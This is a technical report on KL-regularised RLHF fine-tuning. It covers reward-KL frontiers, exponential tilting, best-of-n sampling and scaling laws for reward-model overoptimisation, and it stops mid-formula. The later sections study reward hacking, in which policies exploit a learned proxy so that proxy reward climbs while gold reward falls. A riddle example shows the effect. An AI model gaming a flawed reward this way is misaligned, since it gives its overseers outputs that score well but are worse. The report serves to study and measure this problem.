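# Why reward flattens as KL grows in KL-regularised fine-tuning, and why robustness guarantees are local to the initial policy

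## Fine-tuning with a KL penalty and the curve of reward against KL

KL-regularised fine-tuning trains a language model to produce responses that score highly on some reward while keeping the model close to where it started. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The method is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn text predictors into assistants. In a typical run, the reward rises fast at first and then more slowly as the KL grows, and an independent measure of quality often stops rising, or falls, once the model has moved far enough. Most mathematical guarantees against errors in the reward also cover only models close to the initial one.

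In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for picking actions. Here, the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. The *initial policy* is the model before reward fine-tuning starts. It is usually already competent, since developers tend to train it on example answers first. It is also the fixed reference point for measuring KL.

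### Where the reward comes from

Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so the reward has to come from people's judgements. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of four responses to the same input, and the experimenters trained a reward model to predict those choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers compare two summaries of the same Reddit post. They trained a reward model to predict which summary the labellers would choose, then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly. They released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

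A *reward model* is a language model with an extra output: one number for each prompt and response. Its training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which a labeller prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

A response that scores one unit of reward higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Only differences in reward matter, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted every reward model so that the initial policy's average reward is zero, so their curves of reward against KL start at the origin.

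The *true reward* is the quantity the designer cares about, but it is not available during training. Training instead maximises the *proxy reward*, normally the reward model's output. Comparing the two takes a great many human labels, so experimenters often use a stronger reward model in place of the true reward and call its score the *gold reward*. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label all the comparisons, then trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. The gold reward may differ from what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

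### KL divergence for a policy with three responses

Write π for the new policy and π₀ for the initial one. For a single prompt,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y)/π₀(y)],

with the sum running over all responses y. The fraction inside the logarithm is the *density ratio*. To estimate the KL, one draws responses from the new policy, takes the logarithm of each density ratio and averages. Natural logarithms give a result in nats. With many prompts, one averages over those too.

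Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The initial policy gives A probability 1/2, B 1/4 and C 1/4, and fine-tuning changes these to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The density ratios are 1/2, 1 and 2, so

KL = ¼ ln ½ + ¼ ln 1 + ½ ln 2 = −0.173 + 0 + 0.347 ≈ 0.173 nats.

A response that has become less likely contributes a negative term to the KL divergence, but the total is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

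KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. A policy that always answers C has a KL of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats from the initial policy. In the other direction the divergence is infinite, because the initial policy sometimes answers A or B and the new one never does. RLHF uses the first direction, so a policy can drop responses and still have a finite KL, but its KL is infinite if it ever gives a response to which the initial policy assigns zero probability. A policy with a finite KL therefore only reweights responses that the initial policy could already have produced.

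### Two objectives and one frontier

The usual objective subtracts a penalty from the expected reward:

maximise E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀).

The coefficient β is the amount of reward the objective subtracts for each nat of KL divergence from the initial policy. Some papers use β for the inverse. The objective is older than RLHF for language models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) traces it to work from 2017 and 2019 under the names "conservative fine-tuning" and "KL-control". Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

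In practice the KL penalty can be very small. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses a coefficient of 0.001 and reports KLs typically below 100 nats, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 units of reward. The paper suggests that the penalty may have been unnecessary.

An alternative is to fix a *KL budget* K and

maximise E_π[r] subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ K,

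which is how Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, state the problem. The two versions lead to the same policies, and the reason is short. Take the policy that maximises the penalised objective at some β, and let K be its KL. If another policy had a higher reward and a KL no larger than K, it would also have a higher penalised objective, which contradicts the choice of the first policy. So the penalised optimum also solves the constrained problem at its own K. Going the other way, lowering β from infinity towards zero moves the KL of the optimum continuously from zero up to the point where the policy gives only the highest-reward responses, so every budget in between corresponds to some β. The highest reward reached at each KL is the *reward–KL frontier*.

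The penalised problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. This is *exponential tilting*: each response keeps its initial probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. To see that it is optimal, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

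In the three-response example, let A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2. Tilting then gives these policies:

| β | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1.44 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.173 |
| 0.72 | 0.09, 0.18, 0.73 | 1.64 | 0.564 |
| 0.48 | 0.03, 0.11, 0.86 | 1.84 | 0.904 |
| approaching 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.386 |

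Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it sums over every possible response. Developers instead approximate the optimal policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The trained policy therefore lies on or below the frontier. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves the tilting formula for the reward and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

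### Best-of-n

There is a way to raise reward without changing the model at all. *Best-of-n* draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The procedure defines a new policy, and papers usually give its KL from the initial policy as

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from ranking responses by reward. If u is the fraction of initial responses that score below a given one, the largest of n independent draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at u. This is also the density ratio, because u is uniform under the initial policy. Its logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/n under best-of-n, so the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n. KL therefore grows only logarithmically with n, from 5.9 nats at a thousand draws to 10 at sixty thousand.

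Treating u as continuous means assuming that no response turns up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the KL. In their simplest example, with two equally likely responses, the KL never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the three-response example, best-of-2 gives A, B and C probabilities of 4/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the KL is 0.141 nats, while the formula gives 0.193. The approximation is good when n² times the probability of the likeliest response is far below one, which is generally true of long free-form answers at moderate n but not of one-word answers.

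### How researchers draw the curve

A reward–KL plot shows some reward against the KL from the initial policy. It often uses the square root of the KL instead, because for small changes in the policy, KL grows with the square of the change. The points come from one of two procedures.

One way to plot reward against KL is to follow a single training run, saving checkpoints and estimating the KL and reward of each. Gao and colleagues did this for most of their runs with the penalty switched off, since the KL rises steadily during training anyway. The other way is to train to the end several times with different values of β and plot one point per run. Stiennon and colleagues did this, and it is a common way to compare algorithms. For example, *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) sweeps β for each method and compares their rewards at the same KL. Rafailov,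 Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, drew both kinds of plot for DPO and two related algorithms. They used seven values of β at three model sizes, with one set of plots showing only the endpoints and another adding four intermediate checkpoints per run.

The two procedures can give different curves, because an endpoint approximates the optimum for its β, whereas a checkpoint is a policy that training passed through. Gao and colleagues found that varying the penalty did not measurably change the gold reward at a given KL, so on that measure the penalty acted like early stopping. Runs with a penalty did reach a higher proxy reward at the same KL. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend heavily on training settings.

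Aouad and colleagues draw 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and reweight them by the tilting formula over a range of β, without training a policy. This removes the effect of an imperfect optimiser, but it also limits the KL to at most ln 8,192, about 9 nats.

In the study of reward errors, most plots of reward against KL show two curves, one for the proxy reward and one for a gold or human score of the same policies. The second curve shows how the gold or human score changed as training or selection optimised the proxy. It is not a frontier, because another policy at the same KL might well score higher. *Overoptimisation* is the regime in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

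### Whole responses and single tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The logarithm of the density ratio is therefore a sum over tokens. If the tokens of a 500-token response contribute 0.02 nats each on average (the *per-token KL*), the total (the *sequence KL*) is 10 nats. Training code uses the same sum and applies the penalty at every token, while the reward model's score usually comes only at the end of the response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

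Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, averages its KL penalty over the tokens of each response. If a policy's responses double in length with the same drift per token, the sequence KL doubles but the penalty stays the same. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the reference in the penalty is sometimes a recent version of the policy, so the KL measures the size of a step rather than the distance from the initial policy. In this report, KL means the sequence KL from the initial policy unless stated otherwise.

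### Two meanings of "held-out"

Papers use "held-out reward" in two senses, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contains an example of each. In one experiment, the policy answered prompts outside its training set, and the reward model used to train the policy scored the answers. In another, the experimenters split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then fine-tuned policies against one model and scored them with the other.

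New prompts can show whether the policy's gains carry over to prompts it did not train on, but they cannot show overoptimisation. A reward model that overrates long answers, for example, will overrate them on new prompts too, so a policy that has learned to write long answers will score well on both training and new prompts. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots reward-model score on a held-out validation set against KL. This is a fair way to compare how efficiently two algorithms raise the score, but it does not show whether the responses got better.

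An independent judge can settle this question, but only as far as it really is independent. In the split-half experiment, the two reward models agreed early in training and later separated, with the second model giving the lower score. The researchers did not treat the test as conclusive, because two models trained on the same pool of comparisons may make the same errors. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. Stiennon and colleagues paid human labellers, who come closest to the true reward and cost the most. From here on, "held-out reward" means the score from a judge or reward model that played no part in training.

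### The KL ball, and three reasons for a flat curve

The *KL ball* of radius K is the set of all policies whose KL from the initial policy is at most K. It is a natural "local" set because a statement about the whole ball covers any policy that training finds within a KL budget of K. There also tends to be some data supporting the proxy for policies in the ball, since reward models usually learn from responses produced by the initial policy or a similar one.

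Three effects can flatten the curve of reward against KL. The first is *diminishing returns*, which appear even when the reward is exactly right. In the table above, the first 0.17 nats add 0.50 to the expected reward and the last 0.48 nats add 0.16. The second is *exhausted information*. A finite number of comparisons can distinguish the best responses from good ones only up to some precision, and once the policy reaches that limit, extra KL adds no true reward. The third is a *misleading proxy*, which gives high scores to some bad responses. A policy that moves towards those responses loses true reward while its proxy reward keeps rising.

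## Why the curve flattens even when the reward is correct

Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward, so that only diminishing returns can flatten the reward–KL frontier. A policy's *gain* is its expected reward minus that of the initial policy.

### The frontier is concave and its slope is β

Suppose two policies on the frontier have KLs K₁ and K₂, and a fair coin toss decides which one generates each response. The mixture's expected reward is exactly halfway between theirs, and its KL is at most halfway between K₁ and K₂ because KL divergence is convex. The frontier at the midpoint is therefore at least as high as the straight line joining the two points. The same argument works with a biased coin, so the frontier is concave. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) uses the same two facts about reward and KL to prove that tilting is optimal.

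The slope comes from the penalised objective. Write G(K) for the height of the frontier at K, and let K* be the KL of the tilted policy for some β. No policy has a higher penalised objective than this one, so for every K

G(K) ≤ G(K*) + β(K − K*).

The right-hand side is a straight line of slope β. The line touches the frontier at K* and never passes below it, so it is the tangent there. β is therefore the rate at which reward rises per nat of KL at that point. In the three-response example, the frontier rises by 0.39 over the 0.39 nats between the rows for β = 1.44 and β = 0.72, so its average slope is 1.0, which lies between the two values of β as expected.

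With many prompts, the KL limit usually applies to the average over prompts, as in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024). A single β holds for every prompt, and the optimal policy uses its KL on the prompts where a nat raises reward the most. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead caps the KL separately at each prompt. This rules out some policies that the average limit allows, so it can lower the reward-KL frontier but cannot raise it.

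### The square-root law for small KL

For a tilted policy, the logarithm of the density ratio is t·r − ln Z, where t = 1/β. Averaging it over the policy's own responses gives

KL = t·E_π[r] − ln Z.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) writes the KL in this way and adds that the derivative of ln Z with respect to t is the expected reward. That is enough to find the shape of the curve near zero. If the reward has mean μ and variance v under the initial policy, then for small t

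ln Z ≈ tμ + t²v/2.

Differentiating gives an expected reward of μ + tv, so the gain is about tv. Substituting into the formula for KL gives about t²v/2. Eliminating t leaves

gain ≈ √(2vK).

The gain is proportional to the size of the tilt and the KL to its square, so the gain grows as the square root of the KL. In the three-response example, the variance is 0.6875, so this law predicts a gain of 0.49 at 0.173 nats, where the exact gain is 0.50. At 0.904 nats it predicts 1.11, and the exact gain is 1.09. The law fails only near the end of the curve, where it predicts 1.38 but the exact gain is 1.25, the most any policy can achieve.

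For a given small KL, the achievable gain in reward depends only on the variance of the reward under the initial policy. If that policy's responses are all about equally good, a small KL allows little improvement, even with a perfect reward model.

### An upper bound for every policy

The small-KL law describes the best policies near the initial one. A bound that holds at any KL follows from the *entropy inequality*, which states that for any function f of the response,

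E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + ln E_π₀[exp f].

The right side minus the left is the KL divergence from π to the policy that tilts π₀ by exp f, and no KL divergence is negative. Now set f = t(r − μ) for some positive t and divide by t:

gain ≤ K/t + (1/t) ln E_π₀[exp(t(r − μ))].

To go further, one needs to know how often the initial policy produces very high rewards. A reward is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if the logarithm above is at most t²σ²/2 for every t, which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The bound then becomes K/t + tσ²/2. It is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal, and

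gain ≤ σ√(2K).

Mroueh proved this for any policy with a finite KL, whatever the training method, and concluded that the barrier "can not be broken with a better algorithm". Aouad and colleagues use the same short argument to prove half of a result, and the other half concerns the amount of preference data. The parameter σ is never smaller than the standard deviation of the reward, so the bound is consistent with the small-KL law.

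A reward that always lies in an interval of width R is sub-Gaussian with σ = R/2, so the gain is at most R√(K/2). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) derives this form from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions with a given KL divergence. At two nats the bound equals R, which no gain can exceed anyway, so beyond that point the bound adds no information. The frontier itself stops rising once the policy gives only top-scoring responses, which happens at ln(1/p) nats if the initial policy gives such responses with probability p.

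### Gaussian rewards

Suppose the initial policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying the density by exp(r/β) gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and mean μ + σ²/β. The gain is σ²/β and the KL is σ²/(2β²), so

gain = σ√(2K).

Exponential tilting therefore attains the upper bound at every KL. Doubling the gain requires four times the KL. A gain of σ requires 0.5 nats, 2σ requires 2 nats and 4σ requires 8 nats. At 2 nats, another nat adds about 0.5σ, and at 8 nats it adds about 0.25σ. The curve rises sharply and then climbs slowly, even though the reward model is perfect.

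Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived an exact formula for the gain of the tilted policy with any reward distribution:

gain = β [KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π)].

The formula follows from averaging the log density ratio, r/β − ln Z, under each policy and subtracting. It shows that the square-root law is not universal, but the paper goes too far in presenting it as a disproof of the law. β shrinks as the KL grows. For Gaussian rewards, β equals σ/√(2K) and both divergences equal K, so the formula gives σ√(2K) again.

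How much the curve flattens depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution. If the rewards instead follow an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1, a gain of g requires a KL of g − ln(1 + g) nats. At 1.84 nats the best possible gain is about 3.3, compared with 1.9 for a Gaussian reward with the same standard deviation, and the slope falls towards 1 rather than 0. This agrees with Mroueh's bound for *sub-gamma* rewards, which adds a term proportional to K because their tails are heavier than Gaussian. Mroueh suggests raising the best possible gain by starting from a model whose rewards have a fatter tail.

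### Best-of-16

With a continuous reward, best-of-16 has a KL of ln 16 − 15/16 ≈ 1.84 nats. If the rewards are Gaussian, its gain is the average maximum of 16 standard normal draws, about 1.77σ. The upper bound at that KL is 1.92σ, so best-of-16 gets 92% of the largest possible gain. Tilting could reach 1.77σ with 1.56 nats. The same calculation for other values of n gives:

| n | KL (nats) | Gain of best-of-n | Upper bound | Share |
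|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51σ | 2.69σ | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 94% |

Going from 16 to 1,000 samples costs more than 60 times as much computation and does not quite double the gain.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, the reward is often 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the initial policy is right 20% of the time on some prompt. The cheapest way to reach a success rate of s is to scale up all the correct responses by one factor and scale down all the wrong ones by another, which costs

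s ln(s/0.2) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/0.8) nats.

| Success rate | KL (nats) | β |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | infinite |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 1.34 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 1.54 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 1.61 | approaching 0 |

The frontier reaches its ceiling at ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats and is exactly flat beyond that point. The policy there is the initial policy with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this policy the filtered model and proves that it is the closest fully correct policy to the initial one.

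Many other policies are also fully correct, and all get the same reward at a higher KL. In Dymetman's toy example, three of five possible responses are correct, with initial probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. The filtered model has a KL of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. A policy that always gives the first response has a KL of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. Its KL is 1.61 nats higher for the same reward, and it no longer gives the other two correct responses.

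Averaged over a real set of prompts, the curve bends gradually instead of having a sharp corner, because prompts reach their ceilings at different KL values. A prompt with an initial success rate of 90% reaches its ceiling at 0.1 nats, and one with a rate of 1% reaches it at 4.6 nats.

### When best-of-n is close to the optimal tilt

Best-of-n and exponential tilting both favour high-reward responses but weight them differently. For a response that outscores a fraction u of the initial policy's responses, the density ratio of best-of-n is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which never exceeds n, whereas the tilt's ratio grows exponentially with the reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the two ratios to find when the policies coincide. Equating their logarithms shows that the reward must be a linear function of ln u. In that case, the gap between a response's reward and the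 highest possible reward follows an exponential distribution, and best-of-n is an exact tilt for every n.

Best-of-n also lies exactly on the frontier when responses are simply right or wrong and it breaks ties at random. It then scales all the correct responses by one factor and all the wrong ones by another, as the optimal policy does. A plot that uses the usual KL formula can still misplace it. With an initial success rate of 20%, best-of-16 succeeds 97% of the time and has a KL of 1.44 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats, which is more than a policy needs to be right every time. This is too high because, as Beirami and colleagues found, the formula is only an upper bound when responses can tie.

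Best-of-n falls further short of the optimal tilt when rewards have heavier tails. For the exponential rewards above, best-of-16 gains 2.38, which is only 72% of the 3.29 that the optimal tilt gains at the same KL.

General theorems mostly cover bounded rewards. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* summarises earlier results showing that best-of-n approaches the constrained optimum as n grows, for bounded rewards and under some regularity conditions. Mroueh gives a finite-n bound in which the KL from best-of-n to the tilted policy with budget ln n shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially as β falls, so it can be very loose when optimisation is strong.

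Drawing a random number of samples can do better than drawing a fixed number. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* analyses Best-of-Poisson, which draws n from a Poisson distribution and then samples n responses. When the reward is a response's percentile under the initial policy, the method's KL is within 0.007 nats of the optimal tilt's. This result does not carry over to a Gaussian or heavy-tailed score.

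Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how close best-of-n comes to the frontier in practice. They tested a 1-billion-parameter model on summarising Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model on answering harmful prompts safely. They estimated the frontier by drawing 10,000 responses per prompt from the initial policy and reweighting them with the tilting formula. On both tasks, best-of-n lay on or near the estimated frontier for every n they tried, up to 10,000. The estimates converged more slowly at small β, where a few high-reward samples dominate the average. With 10,000 samples, the estimates also cannot exceed a KL of 9.2 nats or the reward of the best response drawn, so the evidence is weaker at high KL.

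### Frontiers measured in training

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on a task where they knew the true reward. The policy had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and chose the preferred response in each training pair. The initial policy was GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on film reviews. The team did 22 training runs across several methods, varying how far each policy could move from the initial one. They used target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO, and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO. Every 100 steps, they recorded the average true reward and sequence KL on test prompts.

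DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL, beating even a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's score. That version had no reward error, so its lower curve must come from the optimisation. The experiment used one simple task and a small model, so it does not establish that DPO is generally better. It also compared the methods only with each other, so the ideal frontier may lie above DPO's curve too.

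*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* found no such gap between PPO and its own algorithm, KLQ, which learns an estimate of future reward for each possible next token and derives the policy from it. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries and on single replies in a dialogue, varied the KL penalty, and plotted the final reward-model score on new prompts. The two algorithms' curves were very similar on both tasks. In places the score fell as the KL rose, which cannot happen on an ideal frontier. The researchers attributed this to training noise. Each run took about five hours on four GPUs, which limited how many they could repeat.

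When GPT-4o mini compared the final responses, it preferred KLQ's at every penalty tested, although the confidence intervals were wide with only 32 prompts per dataset. Still, two policies with nearly the same reward and KL can produce noticeably different responses.

PPO and GRPO can have similar curves and both be well below the frontier. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained policies with both algorithms on their two tasks, searched extensively over settings and kept the best runs. Both stayed well below the estimated frontier at every KL tested. They regard this as a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. Two tasks with fairly small models are not enough to establish that, but the gap shows that a training curve can flatten even when a higher reward is possible at the same KL.

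### Why real training lies below the frontier

Some changes to a policy add KL without changing its expected reward. If we group the responses to a prompt by reward, the KL between the new and initial policies is exactly the KL between their reward distributions plus the average KL within the groups. Only the first term can affect the expected reward. Exponential tilting makes the second term zero, because it multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same reward by the same factor.

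Suppose the initial policy opens one response in ten with "Certainly", and this opening is unrelated to the reward. Always opening this way adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of KL without raising the reward. With Gaussian rewards, a KL of 4.5 nats could raise the mean reward by up to 3σ. If 2.3 of those nats come from the opening word, the remaining 2.2 can raise it by at most 2.1σ.

The KL penalty discourages such waste, but a very small β does so only weakly.

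In *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, giving a reward of 1 when the final answer matched the correct one. Larger values of β, the weight on the KL penalty, slowed training but gave more reward at the same KL. With no penalty, the policy reached the same reward only at a much higher KL. A flat stretch in an unpenalised run may therefore reflect drift that raises KL without raising reward, as well as diminishing returns.

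The curve also depends on how training delivers the reward. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) spread each response's reward over its tokens, in proportion to the reward model's attention to each one, instead of giving it all at the end. They proved that this does not change which policies maximise the reward, but the policies trained this way earned more reward at almost every KL. With the usual end-of-response reward, the KL rose too far and then came back down during training, so a developer who stopped that run at a fixed KL might have stopped it too early.

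A policy can also end up off the frontier because the neural network may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly, which leaves only imperfect policies within reach of training. Dymetman compares two of them in the toy example. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps the three correct answers in their original proportions. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of its responses. The second is correct more often but has about 0.78 nats more KL, so it scores higher on the penalised objective only when β is below about 0.064. Dymetman argues that small penalties reduce diversity in this way, because a slightly higher success rate outweighs a large and mostly wasteful move away from the initial policy.

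## Why held-out reward peaks and falls when the reward is a learned proxy

With a correct reward, the reward–KL frontier can flatten but can't fall, because a larger KL budget still allows every policy that a smaller one did. In many real runs, however, the held-out reward rises, peaks and then falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

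### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this fall systematically. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses to ordinary instructions, always preferring the response with the higher gold score. They trained proxies of different sizes on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO with no KL penalty or best-of-n with n up to 60,000. Under both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell.

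One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winning response was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the winner was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, the winner was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

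### The fitted curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL, and let R be the gold reward minus that of the initial policy. Gao and colleagues fitted

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are positive constants fitted to the data, and β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient of the same name. The αd term is the square-root growth that a correct Gaussian reward would produce. The other term describes how far the gold reward falls below that growth.

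Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, so how well the formulas predict new data matters more than how well they fit. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. A sub-Gaussian reward can gain at most σ√2 per unit of d, but α − β ln d grows without limit as d shrinks. Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the new formula extrapolated much worse.

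To find the peaks, set the derivative to zero. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning it is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at ln d = α/β − 1. Substituting back gives the heights:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at the peak | α²/(4β²) | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
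| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The gold score for best-of-n reaches its maximum at d = α/(2β). A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score itself.

### Why a peak can look like a plateau

Let x be d divided by its value at the peak. The best-of-n formula then becomes

R / R_peak = 1 − (1 − x)².

The gold reward is 96% of its peak when d is 0.8 or 1.2 times its optimal value (x = 0.8 or x = 1.2). Since KL is the square of d, the gold reward stays at or above 96% of its peak for any KL between 0.64 and 1.44 times the optimum. The reinforcement learning formula becomes x(1 − ln x), which is even flatter near the peak, and the range widens to between 0.53 and 1.68 times the optimal KL.

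The range is very wide in samples. If best-of-n peaks at 6 nats, the optimal n is about 1,100, and any n from about 125 to 15,000 comes within 4% of the best gain. Measurement noise makes the peak even harder to see. Suppose the best policy wins 70% of comparisons against the initial one, a gain of 20 points over an even split. Losing 4% of that gain lowers the win rate by 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.4 points with 1,000 comparisons.

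A flat stretch of held-out reward could therefore reflect diminishing returns or a peak before a decline. Measuring reward at higher KL is one way to find out which. At twice the optimal KL, the gain is 17% below its peak under the best-of-n formula and 8% below under the reinforcement learning formula.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α constant across sizes and let only β fall as the proxy grew. A modest fall in β moves the peak to a much higher KL, because the KL at the peak grows exponentially with α/β. If α/β rises from 3 to 3.5, for example, the KL at the peak rises from 55 to 148 nats.

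More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance. To check whether these proxies had trained for too few steps, Gao and colleagues went through the same 2,000 comparisons four times. This did not change the gold score, whereas 8,000 different comparisons, seen once each, improved it substantially. They also found weak evidence that two proxies with equal validation loss are about equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data. The coefficients varied less regularly with data than with proxy size, and Aouad and colleagues note that the experiment produced no explicit law for the amount of data.

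Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy sooner than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n

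Held-out reward peaked and fell at far higher KL with PPO than with best-of-n. Best-of-n only picks among responses from the initial policy, so its KL grows with ln n. Each PPO step starts from the policy produced by the last, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that KL comes from changes that affect neither the proxy reward nor the held-out reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimisation between methods, although it works well within one method.

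PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. PPO has the larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but then peaks at a higher gold reward than best-of-n. A KL budget that is safe for one method can therefore be far too tight or too loose for another.

### Noise slows the gain but does not reverse it

Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise. Under the initial policy, the gold reward is normal with variance σ² and the noise is normal with variance τ², and both have mean zero. Among responses with proxy score p, the average gold reward is then

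p · σ² / (σ² + τ²).

A high proxy score comes partly from quality and partly from luck, in proportion to the variance of each. Gao and colleagues classify this as *regressional* Goodhart. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

Best-of-n and exponential tilting both choose responses by proxy score alone, so the gold gain is always the same fraction of the proxy gain. More optimisation raises the proxy gain, so it raises the gold gain too. For the tilted policy,

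gold gain = ρσ√(2K),

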